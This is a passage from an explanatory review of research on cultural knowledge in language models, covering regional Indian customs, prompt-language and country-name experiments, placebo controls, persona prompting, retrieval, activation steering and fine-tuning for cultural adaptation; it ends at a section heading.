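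Such distances are useful for ranking countries. They can help a developer who has tested a chatbot only on Americans decide where to test it next. But a large distance from the United States doesn't mean people in the other country agree with one another.

### Five regions of India

Evidence about values may not apply to customs, which most knowledge tests cover. For India, Madhusudan and colleagues collected some of the missing data on customs with INDICA, the test that includes the question about gifts for new parents. Each participant answered 611 questions about daily life, and an answer counted as a region's if at least four of its five participants gave it.

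All five regions of India had an agreed answer to 132 questions, and the five answers matched on 52 of these (39.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mainly regional. The 39.4% figure excludes the other 479 questions, on which at least one region had no agreed answer. For those questions, the region may be as poor a proxy for culture as the country.

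However, five people per region are too few to show whether a region is divided or the sample was unlucky. If 80% of people in every region followed the same custom, the chance of at least four matching answers out of five would be 74% in any one region, but only about 22% in all five regions. That is close to the proportion Madhusudan and colleagues found, so many of the missing answers could come from small samples.

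Chance is a much weaker explanation for the 80 questions on which the regions gave different answers. If every region had the same mix of two answers, and people answered independently, chance would produce fewer than ten such conflicts in 611 questions. The scoring rule probably accounts for more of them than chance does. Madhusudan and colleagues counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive fabrics, although silk would be suitable in both regions. Other differences are clearly real. Southerners named *jallikattu*, in which young men try to hold on to a bull, as a harvest festival game, while people from central India named kite flying.

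The regions also look more alike when compared in pairs. Any two agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions that both had an answer for. A model that gave northern answers to everyone would thus be right on most of these questions in any other region. Agreement depends heavily on the subject. All five regions agreed on 22.6% of the questions about traffic and transport but on only 1.8% (two of 109) of those about festivals and rituals, counting questions with missing answers as failures to agree.

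#### How the models did

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,630 questions that named a region. The models gave fully correct answers to between 13.4% and 20.9% of the questions. With half marks for partly correct answers, they scored between 49.5% and 52.6%.

The low first figure partly reflects strict marking. The researchers examined 100 of Claude's partly correct answers and found that 89 lost marks only because they included too much. For example, the expected answer to a question about colours in western India was to avoid black on auspicious holidays, and models lost marks for also mentioning mourning and particular weekdays, though some of these additions might be true. Between 11% and 18% of all answers were simply wrong. So the models had a fair amount of information about Indian customs, but the test can't show how accurately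 they matched each custom to its region.

The clearer evidence comes from 79 multiple-choice questions that didn't name a region and had at least three different regional answers. All eight models favoured central India, choosing its answers 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as they would have if they had treated the regions equally. The range for the north was 1.14 to 1.32. Most models chose western and eastern answers less often than equal treatment would produce. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest this is because Hindi, spoken mainly in the north and centre, dominates Indian-language text online.

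Treating all states equally may not be the right standard. A very large share of Indians live in the Hindi-speaking states, so a model that always gave the most likely answer for an Indian whose state was unknown would also favour those states. But a user in Gujarat or Odisha would still get the wrong custom, and might not realise that it came from another state.

The reference answers may be unreliable too, since five urban professionals might agree on a custom that most villagers in their region don't follow. INDICA is good evidence that a single answer for India often fails, but its answers for each region need checking with many more people.

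### People disagree most about their own country

People who agree on what the custom is may still disagree about whether to follow it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about 63 social situations in which a person could follow either the local custom or a personal preference. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate.

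Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more popular option. Agreement was 80% to 81% when people judged situations in their own country and 88% to 91% when they judged situations in other countries. People also chose to follow the custom themselves less often in their own country (66%) than in distant ones (79%).

One reason may be that locals know when they can safely break a rule. In one Brazilian example, the choice was between accepting a host's coffee and declining it to avoid caffeine late in the day. Of the Brazilians who judged it, 80% thought accepting was appropriate, but only 20% would have done so themselves. If a model's output advised every visitor to drink the coffee, it would match the norm but not what most of these people would do.

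The high agreement about foreign countries isn't a sign of better knowledge, because the instructions told participants which option followed the local expectation, and someone who knew nothing about Nepal could defer to it. The measure also rises when few people judge a situation. Two people who answered at random would score 75% on average, because they either agree completely or split evenly. Uneven numbers of judges could therefore explain part of the gap. Even when judging their own countries, about one person in five rejected the majority's choice, which is a good reason not to mark a single answer as correct.

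The same study supports keeping country in the analysis, because the country where a situation took place was the best predictor of whether people followed the custom. The participant's own country also helped predict this, while age and gender added almost nothing. The models Borah and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern. Country shifted their answers by 7.8%, age by 1% and gender by 0.7%.

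The effect of the setting is hard to interpret because the situations differed in more than location. Each country came with its own customs, such as taking off one's shoes in an Afghan home or not asking Americans about their salaries. The participant's own country is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the situation. Its effect was smaller but still clear. Country also mattered more than age and gender, but Taras and colleagues found that both predict values only weakly, and Borah and colleagues did not test occupation, class, religion or caste.

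### When a country is a fair proxy

Country works best as a proxy for culture on questions about rules that a national government sets and enforces. When Madhusudan and colleagues asked whether cars may have tinted windows, the answer from all five Indian regions was no. The same applies to the structure of a national exam or the age at which children must start school, unless the country leaves these to its states. Habits around these institutions vary more. The five regions agreed on only 13.8% of INDICA's questions about education, even though India has national curricula.

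Country is also a fair proxy for culture when the aim is to describe a national average. A researcher testing whether a model can predict how Algerians and Saudis will answer a survey has to compare the countries, as Eriksson and colleagues did, but the claim should then be about the average. Researchers who have individual answers, as in the World Values Survey, can easily report the between-country share of the variance beside each result to show how much the average leaves out.

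A person's country is at best a first guess at their festivals, family customs and personal values. Region or occupation may be a better guide, but they need the same check, because a region can be as divided as a country. If a chatbot is told only that a user is from India, it can safely explain how to renew an Indian passport, but not what the user's family should cook for a festival.

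## Prompt experiments: what language, country names and irrelevant cues change

Writing to a chatbot in Hindi gives it a clue about the user's culture, and so does writing "I am from India". Most tests combine the two clues by asking about Korea in Korean and about Turkey in Turkish. If the answers differ, the researcher can't tell whether the language or the country is responsible.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect a cultural mistake hidden in a minor detail of an everyday request, using 100 requests for each of ten countries. The mistakes are the kind an outsider might make, such as thanking someone in France with chrysanthemums, which symbolize death there. On average, ten leading models detected the mistake in 69.5% of the American requests but only 37.7% of the Indian ones. The American requests were in English and the Indian ones in Hindi,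 so the gap could come from weaker knowledge of India or weaker comprehension of Hindi. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations with one language per country. They plan to compare Spain, Mexico and Argentina, which share a language.

In a partial comparison, putting the requests for seven countries into English barely changed the average, which was about 47.5% either way. English improved results by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan, and worsened them by 0.9 to 6.3 points in Spain, France and Germany. The language of the prompt therefore explains little of the 32-point gap between the United States and India. How prominent the mistake was mattered far more. The models noticed it 83.2% of the time when a short question was mainly about it, compared with 49.9% when it was a detail in a longer request.

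### The four-cell design

A researcher can separate the effects of language and country by varying each while holding the other fixed. The simplest version has four prompts, two in English and two in the local language, with the country named in one of each pair.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used this design to study personal advice, putting ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad but ageing parents who need support. Two other models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), so advice to take the job would usually score higher than advice to stay. The table gives the average ratings for the eight countries where the local language isn't English.

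| | No country named | "I am from…" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.70 |
| Local language | 3.91 | 3.73 |

Naming the country in English lowered the rating by 0.53, and switching to the local language without naming the country lowered it by 0.32. But once the prompt named the country, the language made almost no difference (0.03). The local language seems to have lowered the rating mainly by indicating where the user lived.

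The averages hide large differences between countries. Prompting in Hindi alone lowered the rating to 3.15, almost as far as naming India in English did (3.05). Prompting in Chinese alone lowered it only to 3.95, while naming China in English lowered it to 3.50. Naming Germany in English raised the rating to 4.40.

The three models also reacted differently to language. When the prompt named the country, using the local language lowered Claude's ratings by 0.14 but raised Gemini's by 0.14 and GPT-5.4's by 0.09. Jeripity Venkata concludes that language pushes Claude and Gemini in opposite directions, but the evidence is weak. The p-values were 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini, and the usual correction for testing three models at once requires a p-value below about 0.017. The prompts also came from Google Translate, so an awkward phrase could have moved the ratings by this much.

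Country names had a larger effect, about 0.5 standard deviations for Claude, 0.6 for GPT-5.4 and 1.2 for Gemini. These figures are imprecise because each model gave only ten answers to the English prompt without a country. Claude's result could be due to chance.

#### What Nigeria can still show

The judges in the audit were given each user's country, even when the prompt to the chatbot left it out. A judge might therefore have rated the same advice differently for an Indian and an American.

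The audit used English as Nigeria's local language, so the Nigerian results can't separate the effect of language from that of country, but they do provide a check on the judges. When the prompts named no country, they had the same wording for Nigeria and the United States, and only the judges' instructions differed. The answers averaged 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, so knowing the country made little difference to the judges here. When the prompt said "I am from Nigeria", the Nigerian average fell to 3.78. This drop of 0.39 is probably the audit's cleanest estimate of the effect of naming a country.

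#### The comparison with survey values

The audit's best-known result is much less reliable. Jeripity Venkata reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than people's values in the same countries, with Japan the only exception. The comparison depends on converting World Values Survey answers to the judges' five-point scale. On attitudes to authority, the converted scores are 1.00 for China and 5.00 for Mexico. A national average can reach the end of a scale only if everyone gives the same extreme answer, so the conversion must have stretched the differences between countries.

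The audit also appears to use the wrong survey questions. It uses Q71 to measure deference to authority and Q75 to measure attitudes to women's careers, but in the survey's seventh wave Q71 is about confidence in the government and Q75 is about confidence in universities. These problems don't affect the comparisons between prompts, which don't need survey data.

### Where the results agree and conflict

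Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2026) ran a similar comparison in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, with ten models, 63 survey questions and 11 languages. Naming a country brought the models' answers closer to those of its people than switching to its language did. Doing both brought the answers no closer than naming the country in an English prompt, which fits the audit's finding that language adds little once the country is known. Durmus and colleagues had also found that naming a country changed a model's answers in the expected direction while translation did not.

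*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) finds no consistent link, across models from Google and OpenAI, between how well a model handles a language and how closely it reflects the values of the people who speak it. The paper uses the combined World and European Values Surveys, which cover 92 countries, and compares the share of a population in favour on each question with the share of a model's answers in favour. The lack of a link could be because developers improve a model's Portuguese partly by training it on translated American text, which would improve its grammar but add little information about Brazil.

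Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that language had a much larger effect. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health and business, none of which mentioned a place, and gave them to five small and mid-sized models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. They translated the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture. It usually chose the culture associated with the answer's original language.

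This is compatible with the audit, where no request named a country and language was the only clue. The models also gave worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, so changing the language affected the quality of the advice as well as its cultural setting.

Jain and Chopra's second experiment is harder to reconcile with the others, because language affected accuracy even when the place was fixed. They translated more than 750 CulturalBench questions about named countries and regions and gave them to Qwen3-14B. The model's accuracy differed between the six languages by far more than chance would explain (the test statistic, H, was 45.5, while chance alone would give about 5).

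The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. A model has to understand Swahili to answer a factual question in it, and a small model often won't. The audit used much stronger models and rated the outlook of their advice, and misunderstanding a phrase affects that rating less. H also measures how surprising a difference is rather than how large it is, so it can't be compared with the audit's points on a five-point scale.

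### A third language

In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) showed four models short statements about social groups and asked whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise each one as a stereotype. They asked about each country in English, Dutch and Chinese, giving nine combinations of country and language.

Prompting in the local language (Dutch for the Netherlands, Chinese for China) did significantly better than prompting in English in four of eight comparisons. But Dutch also beat English on American stereotypes with all four models. Llama's score, for example, rose from 0.272 to 0.355 out of 1. Dutch texts are unlikely to be a better source on American stereotypes than English ones, so the local-language gains alone don't show that a country's language gives a model access to more knowledge about that country.

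In 9 of 12 cases, the best language was not the local one. Since two of the three languages are always foreign, a random choice would be foreign in 8 of 12 cases on average. The experiment therefore shows no benefit from matching the language to the country.

Spliethöver and colleagues suspect that safety training is partly responsible. The models labelled far too many statements as stereotypes, perhaps because developers train them, mostly in English, to be cautious about offensive text. A prompt in another language may weaken that caution. To test this, they compared Mistral and Llama with versions from before instruction training, the stage at which developers usually add such caution. The earlier versions did better on American stereotypes in English (for Llama, 0.406 compared with 0.272) but worse in the Dutch and Chinese settings. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because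 instruction training changes much more than caution. Whatever the cause, the results with the third language show that something other than local knowledge affected the models' performance.

### When a language doesn't identify a culture

Even if its effect were measured perfectly, prompt language would be a poor guide to many users' culture, because countries with different norms share languages. Arabic is the clearest case, since Eriksson and colleagues found that models failed to reproduce the differences between Algerian and Saudi norms. The audit also shows the problem in Spanish. Prompts that didn't name a country averaged 4.05, and adding "I am from Mexico" lowered the average to 3.52, so a Mexican user who didn't name the country would have received advice closer to the American default. English is an even weaker guide, since the same question could come from Lagos, Dublin or Chicago.

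A country can also have many languages. The audit used Hindi to represent India, which would be an odd choice for a Tamil speaker in Chennai. If she wrote in English without mentioning India, she would get the same advice as an American.

Migrants and bilingual people are harder cases still. Two sisters who grew up in Leicester might ask a chatbot whether to take a job far from their parents, one in Hindi and the other in English. Going by the audit's averages, the one writing in Hindi would get much more family-centred advice (3.15 compared with 4.23), although they had the same upbringing. Many bilingual people also use one language at work and another at home, and their views on family duty probably don't change each time they switch. Adding "I am from…" may not help, because the sisters could reasonably say Britain, India or both.

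A chatbot would serve such users better if it treated their language as a weak hint about their culture rather than as proof of it. It could give the sister who wrote in Hindi both options, or ask what her parents expect.

### Names that give the language away

Jain and Chopra's judge may have identified answers as Indian from a few surface details. An answer that mentions rupees and a Mrs Sharma looks Indian even if its advice is the same as in English.

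Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, measured how much such details matter. They had 12 models write stories and news reports in English, French and Chinese about people in 18 occupations. From these they extracted cultural markers, such as "Monsieur Léon", "Thanksgiving" and the Chinese for "Grandma Li". They then trained a simple classifier to guess which language each marker came from:

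| Version of the marker | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names masked | 55.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

About a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing remained after both controls. Some of that third may be real cultural content, since the markers included "individualism" in English and "collective dedication" in Chinese, which a classifier could tell apart without names. The other roughly two-thirds came from wording and names, which a model can change without changing what the characters do or value.

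Masking can also remove too much. Thanksgiving is a holiday with its own customs, so a story about it is more American than one with a character called Ms. Brown. The unmasked figure therefore probably overstates cultural content, and the masked figure probably understates it. Feng and colleagues also masked only the extracted markers, which appeared in just 6.6% of the stories and reports.

The same study shows that a control can work in one language and fail in another, so researchers have to check it in each one. Feng and colleagues deleted names and words such as "she" to hide the main character's gender. This made the gender much harder to recover in English and Chinese, but a classifier still identified it almost perfectly in French, where adjectives and participles often change with gender.

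### The placebo test

Models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so a prompt can change their answers without containing any information about culture. For example, "I live at house number 45" might alter an answer about table manners as much as "I live in Japan" does. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. If those patients recover as well as the ones who took the drug, the researchers don't attribute the recovery to the drug.

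Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* They gave the models some cues with cultural content, such as a country or a favourite food, and others without it, such as a house number or a favourite planet. They combined both kinds with culturally sensitive questions, for example about etiquette, and with neutral ones, such as general exam questions.

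If a model uses a cue as cultural information, mentioning Japan should change its answers about etiquette but not about physics, and mentioning a house number should change neither. Of the four models, only GPT-4 was fairly stable. The answers from Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied significantly with both kinds of cue and on both kinds of question.

For those three models, a change in the answers after adding a country name is not evidence of cultural knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing either. Suppose adding "Japan" changes 20 out of 100 answers, and adding a house number also changes 20. If 18 of the changes from "Japan" bring the answers closer to what Japanese people say, and only 10 of the changes from the house number do, the country name has conveyed something useful. Researchers therefore need to know the direction of the changes as well as their number.

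#### A study that seems to disagree

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about demographic prompts. They asked GPT-4o and Claude to rate texts for offensiveness or politeness on a five-point scale. Some prompts described a person by gender, race, age, occupation and education. Others gave the person's height, star sign, house number, favourite colour and something they enjoyed.

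The demographic prompts moved the ratings by an average of 0.16 to 0.25 points. Some of these movements followed a pattern. Claude's politeness ratings, for example, moved by 0.16 points for people aged 18 to 24 and 0.26 for those over 65. Among the irrelevant details, no star sign or colour stood out from the others. Schäfer and colleagues concluded that demographic prompting has a more systematic effect than irrelevant details do.

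Part of the difference from Mukherjee's results comes from the models tested. GPT-4o and Claude were stronger than the three models that were unstable in Mukherjee's study, where only GPT-4 was stable. The task also matters, because a model rating an email for politeness can move one step along a scale, whereas any change on a multiple-choice test means a different answer.

The two studies' findings also disagree less than their conclusions do. Schäfer and colleagues found no pattern in which irrelevant details mattered, but those details still changed the ratings substantially, sometimes more than the demographic ones did. They also ran each prompt only once, with the models' usual randomness on, so some of the changes might have appeared even between two runs of the same prompt.

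Jain and Chopra also added random strings of characters to the CulturalBench questions as a placebo. Qwen3-14B's accuracy hardly differed between strings (H was 1.0, less than chance would typically produce). But accuracy fell with every string, and comparing the strings with each other can't reveal a drop common to all of them. A better control would compare each string with the unaltered question.

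### Moving towards the group or towards a stereotype

Once a cue has changed a model's answers, the next step is to compare them with the answers of the people the cue names. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 open-weight models, using English texts that annotators with known backgrounds had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. They compared each model's distribution of ratings with each demographic group's, before and after telling the model to answer as a member of that group.

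Without a demographic cue, most models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Naming the group helped correct this in 10 of the 11 models that had gone through only the first stage of training. But among the 12 models trained further to follow instructions, which are closer to what people use in chatbots, it helped five, left two unchanged and made five worse.

For these instruction-trained models, the cue tended to improve the match with groups the models already represented well. The match improved for White annotators and for men, and worsened for women and for Black and Asian annotators. It worsened most on offensiveness, falling by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

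The next table shows why by comparing, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's average rating differed from the overall average and how far the cue changed the instruction-trained models' ratings.

| Group and task | Real difference | Movement after the cue |
|---|---|---|
| White annotators, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
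| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators, produced one for women that didn't exist, and got the direction wrong for Asian annotators. These are groups within English-language data, so naming a country may have a different effect. But GPT-4o made a similar error when Tao and colleagues named Finland in the prompt, as its answers moved further from those of real Finns.

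An improved match can also mislead, because it doesn't necessarily show that the models know how a group differs. Together, the models underrated politeness, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so nearly any cue that raised their ratings would have brought them closer to every group. Demographic cues raised the ratings and improved the match, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

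### The controls a sound experiment needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its wedding advice for Moroccans. She could ask each question in Arabic, English and Korean. The usual comparison is between the English and Arabic answers, and the Korean answers show whether any change of language would alter the advice in the same way. A native speaker should check each translation.

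In each language, she needs four versions of the prompt: one with no cue, one that names Morocco, one that names Saudi Arabia and one that includes a house number. She should also vary how the cue is phrased. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) reports that wording strongly influences results across seven models and seven datasets, and *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways to describe a person, from "You are a…" to a name such as Ms. Garcia. She should keep the answer format the same throughout, because Khan and colleagues found that changing it can change a model's apparent values.

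Finally, she should repeat every prompt to learn how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Five phrasings, three languages, four cues and ten repeats produce 600 answers per question. A model can easily generate that many, but people can't judge them all, so Moroccans could rate a random sample. She should hide which prompt produced each answer, and mask names and places in some of the answers.

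She can then compare how well each version suits the Moroccan judges:

- If the house number improves the advice as much as "Morocco" does, the country name has probably conveyed nothing about culture.
- If "Saudi Arabia" works as well as "Morocco", the model may know something about Arab weddings in general, but the experiment gives no sign that it can tell the two countries apart.
- If "Morocco" works best in all three languages, and still does when names are masked, the model has used knowledge about Morocco.
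- If "Morocco" works best only in Arabic, the knowledge may be there but out of reach for a Moroccan who writes in English.

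## Adaptation experiments: prompting, steering and retraining a model for a culture

If a chatbot gives Moroccan users advice suited to American weddings, its developer has four main ways to change it. She can write a better prompt, supply documents for the model to read, steer the model by altering its internal numbers as it runs, or train it further. The first two work with any chatbot. Steering requires direct access to the model, so researchers mostly study it on smaller models that anyone can download.

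Whichever method she picks, she needs one proxy to define whom she is adapting the model to and another to judge whether it worked.

### Prompts: from nationality to values

Naming a country in the prompt is the simplest method, and Tao and colleagues found that it usually helps but sometimes backfires. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) reports similar results on Hofstede's dimensions. Most of its eight models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, resembled the United States by default. When the prompt named a country, seven of the eight moved closer to it. The models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

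AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, wrote more detailed prompts. They paired Egyptians who had answered the World Values Survey with Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status, which gave 303 profiles per country. Each prompt described one of these people, including where in the country they lived, and told the model to answer a survey question as that person. The team compared the model's answer with the real person's. They left out questions on which the paired Egyptian and American agreed, because those can't show whether a model distinguishes the two countries.

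GPT-3.5 gave the American's exact answer 39% of the time and the Egyptian's 26%. Across the four models in the study, answers matched better for people with more education and a higher social class.

To improve the Egyptian results, the researchers tried what they call anthropological prompting. Before answering, the model had to consider how insiders and outsiders see the culture, the person's social position and experiences, and the time and place. With English prompts, GPT-3.5's exact matches rose from 24.4% to 28.4%. The match also became more even across social classes.

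The anthropology may not explain the improvement. The new prompt also let the model reason before answering, which might have helped on its own, while the ordinary prompt asked only for a number. The experiment needed a third prompt that asked the model to think about the person without mentioning anthropology. Translating the ordinary prompt into Arabic raised exact matches from 23.4% to 28.6%, about as much as the new prompt did.

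Adding demographic details can help only so much, because people of the same age, class and country still disagree. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, describe people by their values instead. They took individual respondents' answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and had a language model turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". The ten sentences from one respondent make up a persona. They gave the persona to a model, asked it a different survey question and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. Averaging these probabilities over many personas from Ghana gives a prediction for Ghana.

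They tested 12 models on 35 other WVS questions in ten countries and territories. In most cases, value personas predicted the national averages better than country names did, with the largest gains in places such as Ghana that models usually represent poorly. The personas also predicted the averages better than demographic descriptions did. Adding the person's nationality to the ten sentences made only a modest difference, so for these questions the country name seems to have been a rough substitute for values.

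However, the test questions were often close to the original ten. The original ten cover the importance of God, and the test questions include the importance of religion and how often people attend services. A model can do well on these by knowing that believers go to church more often. The method also needs survey data from the target population, and few people would answer ten questions on topics like God and abortion before using a chatbot. Abels and colleagues claim to predict populations, not individuals.

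Even with value personas, the simulated people disagreed far less than real ones. To correct this, the researchers adjusted the model's probabilities:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(βrₖ)

pₖ is the model's probability for an option, rₖ is the option's number on the scale, and qₖ is the corrected probability. A larger T flattens the distribution, and β tilts it towards one end. Suppose the model gives the five options on a scale probabilities of 1%, 4%, 10%, 75% and 10%, for an average answer of 3.89. Setting T to 2 spreads the answers out but lowers the average to 3.61. Choosing β to restore the original average gives 3%, 7%, 14%, 51% and 25%. This correction brought the spread of the model's answers much closer to that of human answers. But it only adds variation to each question separately, so it can't show why two Ghanaians disagree.

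### Retrieved documents

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* notes that prompting works less well for cultures the model learned little about. Retrieval can supply the missing information. The developer collects documents, such as pages about local etiquette, and when a user asks a question, a search program adds relevant passages to the prompt.

Arif and colleagues tested what happens after the search by writing a norm directly into prompts about 75 countries. The norm was either the custom documented in the Cultural Atlas or its opposite. For the birthday party in Indonesia, the opposite version said that people open presents immediately. The table shows how often the models' advice fitted the Atlas.

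| The prompt included | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The country and the documented norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and the opposite norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

The models' high scores when the prompt included the documented norm mainly show that they follow the prompt. When the prompt gave the opposite norm, they followed that too, and their advice matched the Atlas less often than when the prompt named no country.

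The answers depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false norm. When it attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, only 5% to 8% of the answers still fitted the Atlas. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, the figure rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. Retrieved pages usually come with a title and a source, so models are likely to treat them more like the guide. A chatbot that retrieves from travel sites may therefore confidently give people a tourist's version of their own customs.

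Ignoring the prompt isn't always better, because "false" here means contrary to the Atlas, which records the dominant custom. For example, an Indonesian user might mention that her family opens presents straight away, and a model that corrected her would be wrong about her family.

### Steering: changing the numbers inside the model

A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Almost all the studies in the 2024 survey by Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues were black-box, meaning they examined only the model's answers. White-box studies, which also examine the activations, have since become more common.

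*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example of a model that had local knowledge but didn't use it by default. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there.

They measured this gap with questions that offered one American and one local option, such as which of two names is more likely "here". They compared English prompts that named the user's country with prompts in the local language that didn't. Naming the country raised accuracy by 20 percentage points for the larger of two Llama models and by 37 for the smaller.

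Activation steering is meant to give the same benefit without naming the country in the question. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted the average without the sentence from the average with it. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but if the averages were just (3, 1) with the sentence and (1, 2) without it, the difference would be (2, −1). They then asked a question that didn't name a country and added the difference to the model's activations as it answered, which would turn (4, 4) into (6, 3). A researcher can multiply the difference to strengthen its effect.

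The next table shows how often the model chose the local option. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Country | No country named | Steered with the other countries' average | Steered with its own difference | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |
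| United States | 59.9% | 66.4% | 74.3% | 89.5% |

Steering with a country's own difference gave less benefit than naming the country, ranging from a quarter as much for France to about three-fifths as much for Russia and Bangladesh.

#### A culture or a country's name?

To build what they describe as a direction for cultural customization, Veselovsky and colleagues used prompts that differed by a sentence naming a country, so the direction may represent little more than the country's name.

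The results for different kinds of question support this suspicion. A direction built only from questions about personal names raised the share of local answers on questions about cities from 42.6% to 66.7%. On CulturalBench, which asks about customs, it raised the share only from 75.2% to 76.9%, while naming the country raised it to 86.0%. A model can pick out a Russian city by associating its name with Russia, but answering a question about customs takes more than such an association.

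A country's name can't be the whole explanation, though, because Turkish answers also improved when the researchers used the average of the other countries' directions. This average seems to make the model answer for wherever the language suggests the user lives. The researchers worried that it only made the model avoid American options, but that is less plausible because it also raised the share of American answers to English questions and still helped when the options came from several different cultures. A tendency to answer locally could be very useful in a chatbot, but it isn't a representation of any culture.

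Arif and colleagues found that countries whose people gave similar answers to the World Values Survey also tended to have similar activations, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.52 across 43 countries. But neighbouring countries often share a language or religion, and people write about them in similar ways, so the correlation doesn't show that the activations represent values. A stricter test would be to build a direction from descriptions of customs with every place name removed, then check whether it helps a model distinguish Algerian advice from Saudi advice.

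#### Blocking a false norm

Arif and colleagues also looked inside the models to find out why a false norm in the prompt overrides what they learned in training. In most layers, a mechanism called attention lets a model use earlier words as it generates text. The researchers used attention knockout to block access to the false norm while leaving the rest of the prompt accessible.

Of the questions that Llama answered correctly when the prompt gave only the country, it answered only 25.5% correctly after the false norm was added. Blocking the norm in every layer, which is almost the same as deleting it, raised this to 88.9%. But blocking it in just four of the 32 layers raised the figure to 66.0%. In Gemma, blocking it in six of 48 layers raised the figure from 17.6% to 73.2%. The false norm therefore has most of its effect in a narrow part of each model, and the correct answer remains available.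 Teaching these models more facts about Indonesia wouldn't solve the problem, because they also need to weigh those facts against what the prompt says.

### Further training

Developers who adapt a model by training often leave its original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called a LoRA adapter. They can train one adapter for Korea and another for Turkey, and switch between them.

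*CultureLLM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to train models on survey answers. It took 50 WVS questions, generated variations with the same meaning, and trained a separate model for each of nine cultures and one for all nine together. On 60 datasets related to culture, the models did 8.1% better than GPT-3.5 and about as well as GPT-4.

Much of that test involved recognising offensive language, and it isn't obvious why learning how Koreans rate the importance of family would help a model recognise a Korean insult. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach with newer models and ten groups defined by language and country. Survey training raised a basic Llama model's average score on offensive language from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100, but it lowered the score from 30.0 to 28.0 for the version that could already follow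 instructions. Both versions gave fewer unusable answers after training, which suggests that part of what the basic model learned was how to answer in the right format.

The researchers then added Wikipedia articles about each culture, or the short etiquette stories from NormAd, to the survey data. In this comparison, adding NormAd raised the instruction-following Llama's score from 29.6 to 40.9, but made little difference for Gemma (39.2 to 40.0) or Qwen (48.1 to 47.7). Stories about particular situations may be better training material than survey answers, but the evidence comes mainly from Llama.

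They also checked whether each adapter suited its own culture, for example whether the Korean adapter did better on Korean texts than the Turkish or German one. For each culture, they divided its own adapter's score by the best adapter's score, then averaged the ratios. Llama's average was 0.76 with survey training and 0.89 when NormAd was added. They interpret the increase as greater cultural distinctiveness, but the measure can't show that, because ten identical adapters would all tie for best and score a perfect 1. The 0.76 does show that the survey-trained adapters often failed to suit their own cultures.

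#### Home countries and side effects

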